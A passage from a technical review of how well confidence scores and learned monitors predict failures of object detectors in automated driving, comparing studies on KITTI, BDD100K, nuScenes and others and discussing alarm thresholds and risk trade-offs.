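| Confidence scores | 0.854, 18% | 0.735, 31% | 0.798, 42% | 0.701, 17% |
| Last layer | 0.891, 6% | 0.793, 20% | 0.774, 33% | 0.697, 4% |
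| Last layer, weak activations removed | 0.887, 6% | 0.772, 46% | 0.770, 39% | 0.699, 7% |
| Four layers (LFA) | 0.912, 21% | 0.842, 20% | 0.805, 13% | 0.716, 3% |

On BDD100K, the scores are about as informative as the internal features. With DETR, the classifier trained on scores has a higher AUROC than both last-layer monitors and is only 0.007 below LFA. On KITTI, LFA's AUROC is higher than the classifier's by 0.06 with DETR and by 0.11 with Faster R-CNN.

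With DETR on BDD100K, the score monitor misses 42% of the error frames and LFA only 13%. Since their AUROC values are almost equal, this difference may come largely from the choice of alarm threshold. With a lower threshold, the score monitor would miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. If the published F1 values refer to error frames, about 95% of the score monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 89% for LFA, and LFA raised more than three times as many false alarms.

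The reverse happens on KITTI with DETR, where LFA has the highest AUROC but also overlooks the most errors. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR making few errors there, which leaves the data unbalanced. That is hard to reconcile with the last-layer monitor's F1 of 0.95 and AUROC of 0.89. If the F1 refers to error frames, both scores are possible only if about 60% or more of the frames contain an error.

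Some apparent false alarms came from missing annotations rather than from errors by the monitor. In one image, the detector found distant vehicles that the annotators had not marked, and in another it found an unmarked bicycle. These omissions affect the training labels as well as the test.

The gain over the last layer comes partly from the additional layers and partly from the learned weights. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, averaging the four layers with equal weights gives an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for the last layer alone and 0.842 for LFA. The second layer receives the most weight on KITTI and the third on BDD100K, so a developer would have trouble choosing one layer in advance.

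None of these tests involves a deliberate shift between training and test data. In each one, the detector and the monitors were trained on the same dataset that Keser and Knoll used for the test. BDD100K is varied, but the monitors' training data included that variety.

### Missed objects in lidar data

Yatbaz and colleagues monitor CenterPoint, a detector that finds objects in 3D from lidar scans. Their monitor computes five statistics, including the mean and maximum, for each activation map and analyses them over four successive frames.

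These are the AUROC values on nuScenes for missed objects in the corridor ahead:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence score, reversed so that a low score indicates failure | 0.436 |
| The same, averaged over four frames | 0.423 |
| Distance from error-free training frames | 0.617 |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 |

The first two signals use the highest score in the frame, not the mean. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that these signals fall below 0.5 because frames with errors tend to contain more objects. In a frame with ten cars, one is likely to be close and get a very high score, and another is likely to be hidden and missed. The mean confidence might behave differently.

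In Rahman and colleagues' KITTI tests, failures were more common in frames with few boxes, but here they seem to be more common in crowded frames. The different failure labels could explain this, because each additional object is another chance for a miss, while a single miss among many objects hardly lowers the mAP. Whether a simple signal such as the number of boxes rises or falls with failure can therefore depend on how failure is defined, as well as on the dataset.

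The best monitor is still far from reliable. When set to catch 95% of the frames with errors, it also flags 76% of the frames without them. In 1,000 typical frames, about 153 contain an error, and the monitor would catch 145 of them but also raise 643 false alarms. If it only had to catch half of the frames with errors, it would still raise about 200 false alarms alongside 76 correct ones. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using it as one source of evidence among several, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

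A version with one additional layer could also predict errors 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as current ones (0.687 against 0.692). However, when the detector misses an object, it often still misses it 1.5 seconds later. The test does not distinguish these continuing errors from new ones, so it does not show that the monitor can give early warning of new errors.

### Monitors that use only the output

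Monitors that read activation maps don't work with a purchased detector that returns only boxes and scores. Zhang, Oymak and Chen (2021), in *Post-hoc Models for Performance Estimation of Machine Learning Inference*, therefore predict the F1, precision and recall of each image mainly from the final output. Their inputs include:

- the lowest, highest and mean confidence;
- the number of boxes and their smallest and average size;
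- which classes the detector reports, and where in the image;
- simple properties of the image, such as its size and the number of corners in it.

The best version uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

The scores alone don't determine recall, but a model can learn to estimate it from earlier images. If the detector usually missed a third of the people in training images with many small "person" boxes, the model will predict a low recall for the next such image. This statistical pattern can change in a new city.

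On COCO, predictions of F1 had an average calibration error of 1.65 percentage points for the SSD MobileNets detector. Zhang and colleagues give the error of calibrated confidence as about 8 points in one passage and 2.67 in another. Either way, the comparison is uneven, because confidence is on a different scale from F1 and nobody had fitted one to the other. Features of the detector's output were generally more useful than properties of the image.

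Boillet and colleagues predict mAP on scanned documents with a regression model that uses the geometry of the detected objects, not the confidence scores. To test it, they removed the images with the lowest predicted mAP from a test set and measured the detector's mAP on the rest. The better a method ranks the images, the faster mAP rises as they are removed.

The regression model ranked the pages best. The plain average of the probabilities did about as well as the much slower Monte Carlo dropout. Boillet and colleagues suggest that dropout has no advantage because it draws on the same trained network and adds no new information. The regression model learned what a correct result looks like from annotated images. Learning this should be easier for pages than for traffic, since a scan shows one or two large rectangles, so a cluster of small fragments is an obvious sign of failure.

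The best ranking didn't lead to the best selection of images for annotation. When Boillet and colleagues annotated the images with the lowest confidence and retrained the page detector on them, these were the results:

| Method of selection | Images annotated | mAP after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | 86.2% |
| Plain average | 90 | 86.4% |
| Regression model | 120 | 87.4% |
| Dropout, agreement between results | 129 | 91.4% |
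| Dropout, variation in the number of objects | 168 | 92.3% |

The plain average matched random selection with less than a third of the images. The methods used different numbers of images, so the table doesn't give a fair ranking. The order also changed for handwritten lines, where the regression model gave an mAP of 44.4%, the plain average 43.1% and the agreement-based dropout method 36.2%.

Other monitors judge each detection separately. Zhang and colleagues describe meta-regression, which predicts the IoU of a box, and a classifier that sorts boxes into true and false positives. MetaDetect is a method of this type. If two boxes score 0.8, such a monitor might predict an IoU of 0.75 for one and 0.35 for the other, so a system could ignore the second. This is similar to recalibration by box size and position, and it can't account for missed objects either.

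### Training or internal features?

Unlike mean confidence, a learned monitor is trained on labelled failures and usually has access to the detector's internal features. A comparison that changes both at once can't show which one helps.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained monitors for other driving tasks on a system's internal features alone, on its output and other visible information alone, and on both together. One system, LaneSegNet, maps lanes from camera images, and a frame fails if the lanes are off by more than half a metre on average. The other, VAD, plans the car's path for the next three seconds. A plan fails if it deviates from the human driver's path by more than two metres on average or, in another test, if it touches the road edge where the human driver's path did not.

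| Failure | Internal features | Visible information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate lanes | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Deviation from the driver's path | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Contact with the road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

For lanes, the visible information is the output itself, including each lane's shape and confidence score. For planning, it is the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command. Adding internal features never led to a statistically clear improvement. A monitor given only internal features would have looked successful, although the output predicted failure at least as well.

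Training on labelled failures helped in these tests. Advani and colleagues also measured, without using failure labels, how unusual a frame's internal features were compared with those from training. For lanes, the best such measure had an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.773 for a monitor trained to predict failure from the same features. For planning, unusual image features were almost useless for predicting failure, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

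These results may not apply fully to object detectors. The lane test covers only lanes that the system found and matched to a real one, so it leaves out frames where the system found none. Missed objects are the failures least likely to show in the output, and internal features might help more with these failures.

Results on detectors are mixed. In Keser and Knoll's tests, last-layer features improved the AUROC over trained scores by 0.04 to 0.06 on KITTI but lowered it by up to 0.02 on BDD100K. LFA was better than the scores in all four cases, though by less than 0.02 on BDD100K. In Rahman and colleagues' ten-frame tests, last-layer features again added little, while the monitor that used all layers did far better.

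None of these studies gives a detector monitor both the scores and the internal features. None compares the untrained mean with a classifier trained on the same scores under the same label, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from training alone for detectors. The reversed result for the number of boxes on KITTI suggests that this share can be large.

### When the monitor meets new conditions

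A monitor is itself a trained model, so a distribution shift can make its predictions less reliable too. The risk is greatest if the monitor was trained on the same dataset as the detector and takes the detector's features as input. If fog removes every trace of a pedestrian from those features, the monitor can't detect the pedestrian either. It might detect the fog, but only if it has learned to associate something similar with failure.

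In the single-frame tests of Rahman and colleagues, monitors trained on BDD did much worse when moved to KITTI. Their AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.696 with ResNet18 and from 0.795 to 0.587 with ResNet50, which was barely better than mean confidence, at 0.566. Monitors trained on KITTI and moved to BDD had only a small loss, from 0.902 to 0.856 and from 0.846 to 0.825.

Surprisingly, the move to BDD, which includes night and bad weather, did less harm. Failures there may be easier to recognise from the whole image. Features from the network trained on kinds of places reached 0.837 on BDD with ResNet18, which supports this explanation, but only 0.637 with ResNet50, which does not.

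A high AUROC across mixed conditions can also be misleading. Advani and colleagues found that VAD's planned direction was often wrong in turns but rarely on straight roads. The driving command alone, such as "turn left", predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.795. Within sharp turns, however, every monitor was close to chance. Similarly, a detector's monitor could score well by distinguishing night from day, even if it couldn't tell apart failures and successes among the night frames. A developer can check for this by computing the AUROC separately for each condition.

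The term "dataset shift" can also refer to an easier task, in which the data is new to the detector but not to the monitor. Zhang and colleagues applied a detector trained on COCO to images from VOC, another collection of everyday photographs, but trained their monitor on labelled VOC images. The rank correlation between predicted and true F1 was 0.58 for the monitor and 0.28 for confidence. The result shows that a few hundred to a thousand labelled images from the place of use can be valuable, but it is little evidence of how a monitor would perform without them.

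In two other tests, monitors worked well on data they had not trained on. The document monitor of Boillet and colleagues trained on one collection and ranked pages well on another, where the detector's mAP had fallen from 94% to about 60%. The ten-frame monitor reached AUROC values of 0.87 to 0.93 for Faster R-CNN on a dataset that was new to both the monitor and the detector.

The ten-frame monitor had the advantage of learning from a dataset the detector had not been trained on, which a developer can copy. Its training examples therefore included failures caused by a change of dataset. Rahman and colleagues also added artificial fog, snow and rain during training. They did not test the monitor without these measures, so how much the measures contributed is unknown.

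A monitor that still ranks frames well under new conditions may need a new alarm threshold. Suppose it gives failed frames a probability of 0.7 and successful ones 0.3 on familiar roads, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If a new camera raises these values to 0.9 and 0.6, the AUROC is still 1, but the monitor sounds an alarm on every frame. To detect such a change, a developer needs at least a small labelled sample from the new conditions, as with a threshold for mean confidence.

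## What can a safety monitor use the scores for?

For each frame, a monitor in an automated car has to choose whether to trust the detector, slow down or hand control to the driver. A false alarm makes the car brake or hand over control although the detector was right. This usually only wastes time, but needless braking is dangerous in dense traffic. Missing a detector failure is usually worse, because the car then acts on a wrong picture of the road and can kill someone. AUROC, the usual measure for learned monitors, doesn't account for how harmful each error is or show where to set the alarm threshold.

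### Setting an alarm threshold

*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) proposes two tools that help with this choice. One is the rejection curve, which plots the system's accuracy against the share of frames it keeps. The system keeps the frames that the monitor rates most reliable and rejects the rest. With a good monitor, accuracy is high when the system keeps few frames and falls as it keeps more, while a useless monitor gives a flat curve.

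(Zhang and colleagues call the horizontal axis the "declaration rate". Their text defines it as the share of images without a decision, but their curves show the share with one.)

Many researchers plot risk (the error on accepted frames) against coverage (the share of frames accepted). Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) point out in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* that the area under this curve, a common summary, does not show which coverage to choose.

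The other tool, the Risk-Averse Metric, takes into account how bad a wrong decision is. A system gets 1 point for a correct decision, loses C points for a wrong one, and gets 0 if it makes no decision. Zhang and colleagues mostly use C = 0.5.

Suppose a developer has ten labelled frames and wants to set an alarm on mean confidence:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
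| Mean confidence | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Detector's output | good | failed | good | good | good | good | failed | good | failed | failed |

The monitor rejects every frame below the threshold. The last three columns give the total points for different values of C.

| Alarm threshold | Frames trusted | Accuracy on them | C = 0.5 | C = 2 | C = 10 |
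|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 60% | 4 | −2 | −34 |
| 0.70 | 8 | 75% | **5** | 2 | −14 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 83% | 4.5 | **3** | −5 |
| 0.93 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The second and third columns are points on the rejection curve. The best threshold rises with the penalty for an error, and at C = 10 the monitor accepts only one frame in ten because of frame 2. That frame could be a foggy street like the one described earlier, where the few remaining boxes have high scores. If its mean confidence had been 0.62, a threshold of 0.80 would have scored 5 points even at C = 10.

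If a monitor knows the probability p that a frame has failed, trusting the frame earns (1 − p) − C × p points on average. Rejecting it is better if

p > 1 / (1 + C)

This limit is 67% for C = 0.5 and 9% for C = 10. Mean confidence is not such a probability, so a developer needs labelled frames to measure how often frames with a given mean confidence fail.

The metric also has no penalty for making no decision. That may suit a robot that can wait for the next image, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second. With a penalty of A points for each rejection, the limit becomes (1 + A) / (1 + C). If C = 10, increasing A from 0 to 0.5 raises the limit from 9% to 14%.

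A monitor helps only if C, the penalty for an error, is within a certain range. Zhang and colleagues trained monitors that use only the input image, for tasks such as labelling every pixel. In one application, the monitor was worth using for C between 0.14 and 9, and in another only between 0.41 and 0.67. The system should always decide when C is below the application's range and never decide when C is above it.

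*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* gives developers another way to trade off false alarms against missed failures, by deriving a separate bound on a trained monitor's rate of each error. In tests with a drone and a robot arm, the bounds were close to the measured error rates.

The developer also has to decide which errors make a frame a failure. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a criticality between 0 and 1:

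criticality = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)

The three values describe how close the object is, how close it will pass and how soon. With a limit of 20 metres, for example, a pedestrian 10 metres away has k₁ = 1 − (10/20)² = 0.75. If k₂ is 0.5 and k₃ is 0.4, the criticality is 0.93. The pedestrian gets this weight in the safety-weighted recall described earlier.

False positives matter too, because detecting a car that isn't there can make the vehicle brake. Ceccarelli and Montecchi therefore also weight precision by criticality. They suggest that a detector with good weighted precision could be safe on a quiet highway but should not be used in a city unless its weighted recall is also good.

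### Accepting or rejecting a whole image

In 2023, Oksuz and colleagues introduced a test for detectors called self-aware object detection, in which the detector must also decide whether to accept or reject each image. It should accept images that have objects of the classes it knows and reject images that have none.

Each detection's uncertainty is 1 minus its confidence score. The monitor combines these uncertainties into one figure for the image and rejects the image if the figure is too high. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing roughly 110,000 images without known objects from 45,000 images with them. "Top 3" is the average uncertainty of the three detections with the highest confidence scores.

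| Detector and use | Sum | Mean | Top 5 | Top 3 | Top 2 | Top 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, everyday | 0.209 | 0.841 | 0.934 | 0.941 | 0.944 | 0.938 |
| RS R-CNN, everyday | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.935 |
| ATSS, everyday | 0.662 | 0.863 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.926 |
| Deformable DETR, everyday | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.933 |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 0.271 | 0.841 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.960 |
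| ATSS, driving | 0.188 | 0.922 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.957 |

Oksuz and colleagues chose the top 3. The top 2 did slightly better for Faster R-CNN, but the differences are tiny.

The mean does worse because it covers up to 100 detections, most of them noise. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes for a street with three cars. The cars score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and the other 97 boxes score 0.03, so the mean uncertainty is 0.94. For a photograph of a flower, the top three scores might be 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, with the other 97 again at 0.03, which gives a mean uncertainty of 0.96. The two images are almost indistinguishable by the mean, but their top-3 uncertainties are 0.10 and 0.75. An operating threshold would also remove the noise, but it could leave no boxes for the flower.

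The sum probably fails because it grows with the number of boxes. An image with many known objects can then appear more uncertain than one with none.

Oksuz and colleagues needed images without known objects to set the limit for rejection, but their validation set had none, so they made some by blacking out every annotated object. They chose the limit with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the harmonic mean of the share of usable images accepted and the share of unusable images rejected. A monitor that accepts every image has 100% for the first share and 0% for the second, so its balanced accuracy is 0.

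The resulting balanced accuracy was between 86% and 91%. The overall score was much lower because it also covers how accurate and well calibrated the detections are. Deformable DETR scored 88.9% for accepting and rejecting, 41.7% for detection on ordinary test images and 29.6% on corrupted ones, which gave it an overall score of 43.5%. Oksuz and colleagues advise extra care before using such detectors where safety is critical.

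Another weakness of the test for driving is that the monitor would probably reject an image of an empty road, because the image contains no known objects and its top scores should be low. The method for setting the limit makes this more likely, since it counts a street with all its cars blacked out as an image to reject.

### Why unfamiliar images are easier to recognise than degraded ones

Even among images without known objects, some are harder to recognise than others. This is the AUROC for different sources:

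| Source of the unusable images | Everyday detectors | Driving detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Objects365 (everyday scenes) | 0.837 to 0.857 | 0.950 to 0.952 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.974 to 0.981 | 0.973 to 0.974 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.988 to 0.997 |

A house number looks nothing like the objects in the training images, so the detector should not give any box a high score. A kitchen with unknown appliances is more similar to those objects, and the detector gives some boxes high scores by mistake.

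A degraded image is even harder for a monitor to catch, because it contains real objects that the detector recognises. Suppose a street has ten cars, and the three nearest score 0.95 in clear weather and 0.92 in fog. The top-3 uncertainty rises only from 0.05 to 0.08, even if the detector now misses the other seven. This measure uses only the objects that are easiest to detect, so it can stay low while the detector makes dangerous misses among the harder ones.

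The tests also measure different things. In the tests of Oksuz and colleagues, the highest score in an image predicted whether the image contained any known object, with an AUROC of at least 0.926. That is a yes-or-no fact about the image and is the same for every detector, whereas detection performance is a matter of degree and depends on the detector. In the lidar tests of Yatbaz and colleagues, nearly the same signal did worse than chance at predicting missed objects.

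Top scores do contain some information about degradation. For Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs, images with higher uncertainty had lower mAP. This is a trend over thousands of images, and Oksuz and colleagues don't report how reliably uncertainty identifies single images with poor detections.

### Carrying a threshold into bad weather

A developer who can't recognise every bad frame could instead try to limit how many objects the detector misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* tests this with YOLOv8x, a detector trained on everyday photographs, and a target of missing at most 20% of objects.

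The method, conformal risk control, chooses an operating threshold from n labelled images. It takes the highest threshold for which

(n × average share of missed objects + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

The added 1 is a safety margin that counts one further image as a total failure. With 128 images, the average share of missed objects must be at most 19.4% to keep the expected share on new images of the same kind within 20%. This guarantee covers the average, so the detector can still miss every object in a particular image.

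The guarantee doesn't carry over to different conditions. On DAWN, a set of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night.

Separate thresholds for each condition restored the budget, but at a price:

| Images | False positives per image |
|---|---|
| DAWN, four kinds of weather | 1.6 to 6.2 |
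| BDD100K, night | 43 to 117 |

The night-time thresholds are of little practical use because they produce 117 false detections, too many for a car to brake for. The car would also have to detect the current weather, and the study's attempts to recognise fog from the camera image failed. A much lower limit on missed objects is impossible with this detector, because 11% to 18% of objects have no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001.

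The study therefore proposes that the user set the price directly. The setting λ is the number of false positives the user accepts to avoid one missed object. A model estimates the probability p that each box is real, and the system keeps the box if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

This is the same kind of limit as in the Risk-Averse Metric, but it applies to single boxes. The system keeps every box with a probability of at least 9% if λ is 10, or at least 25% if λ is 3.

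The model estimates p from the confidence score, the box's size and position, its overlap with other boxes, and some of the detector's internal values. On BDD100K, its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, but in DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes it put at around 9% were real. At λ = 10, the system would therefore discard some boxes in fog that were worth keeping.

For a fixed λ, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather hardly changed the total cost. A method that chose a threshold for each image from the pattern of its confidence scores failed a test whose criteria had been set in advance.

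The user's λ setting does not yet guarantee a miss rate. The plan is to find the lowest λ that keeps the miss rate within the allowed limit in each condition, and to use it whenever the user's setting is lower. The study doesn't test this step, which would again require labelled images from each condition and a way to recognise that condition on the road.

### Where score checks fit among other monitors

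Dario and colleagues divide monitors into three groups, according to what they check:

- **Operating conditions.** Engineers specify the conditions in which the system is meant to work, known as the operational design domain. The monitor compares sensor readings with these limits. Such rules are explicit, so developers can verify and certify them.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The monitor checks whether the image differs from the training images, without using the detector.
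- **Model behaviour.** The monitor looks for signs of failure in the detector's internal values or output. Confidence thresholds belong here, as do learned monitors, repeated predictions with dropout and checks for boxes that suddenly disappear.

The European aviation safety agency, EASA, uses the concept of an operational design domain in its machine learning guidance. Dario and colleagues also cite EASA among the authorities that stress the need to detect unfamiliar inputs.

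They tested one monitor from each group on a small YOLO detector that looks for the runway during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a normal approach. The second, the input monitor, checked the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. The third compared the raw numbers behind each detection with the range found in correct detections. This is similar to a confidence threshold, but they didn't test a plain threshold on the scores.

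The detector made an error on about 202 of every 1,000 images. The last column shows how many errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random, a check that Dario and colleagues don't include.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 46 | 159 | 41 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 41 | 150 | 39 |
| Model behaviour | 40 | 66 | 21 |
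| All three | 97 | 311 | 82 |

Only the behaviour monitor was clearly better than chance at finding errors in these images. Together, the three monitors still missed more than half of the errors and rejected nearly a third of all images needlessly. Dario and colleagues conclude that such losses of availability are too high for safety-critical use. (A monitor of operating conditions also has another purpose, which is to keep the system within the limits its engineers specified.)

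The result reversed on corrupted images. With the strongest noise, the detector failed on 82% of images. The input monitor rejected every image, while the behaviour monitor caught errors on only 5%. Noise that disturbs the detector can also disturb the numbers the behaviour monitor uses.

But the input monitor doesn't measure whether the detector works on an unfamiliar image. In the strongest fog, it rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the input check first and using the behaviour monitor on the images that pass.

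### One signal among several

There is a case for keeping confidence scores in a monitor because they take almost no extra computation, are available even from a purchased detector and can add information. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the vision system's confidence often predicted failure better than a monitor that used only the image. The sum of the two signals predicted failure better than either alone.

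What a safety monitor can use the scores for depends on the system. Daftry and colleagues' drone monitor did better than the depth software's own uncertainty, which was hardly better than chance for the least accurate of the three depth methods they tested.

The main argument against relying on scores alone is that they come from the same network and image as the detections. A second monitor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose two monitors each catch 60% of failures and raise a false alarm on 10% of good frames. If they are independent and either can trigger the alarm, together they catch 84% of failures, with false alarms on 19% of good frames. If both miss the same failures, they still catch only 60%. Two monitors that use the same list of boxes are likely to be closer to the second case.

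A monitor should also treat low and high scores differently. If the top scores fall sharply on a busy road, slowing down is a precaution with little downside. A high mean confidence is much weaker evidence that the road is clear, because missed objects don't lower it. A developer could therefore let low scores trigger caution but never let high scores cancel an alarm from another monitor, such as one that detects fog or a blocked camera.

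A developer can also use low scores after the drive to choose which recorded frames to annotate first, as Boillet and colleagues did with scanned pages. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes of an annotator's time. The developer should also annotate some randomly chosen frames, because frames with high scores can contain missed objects too.
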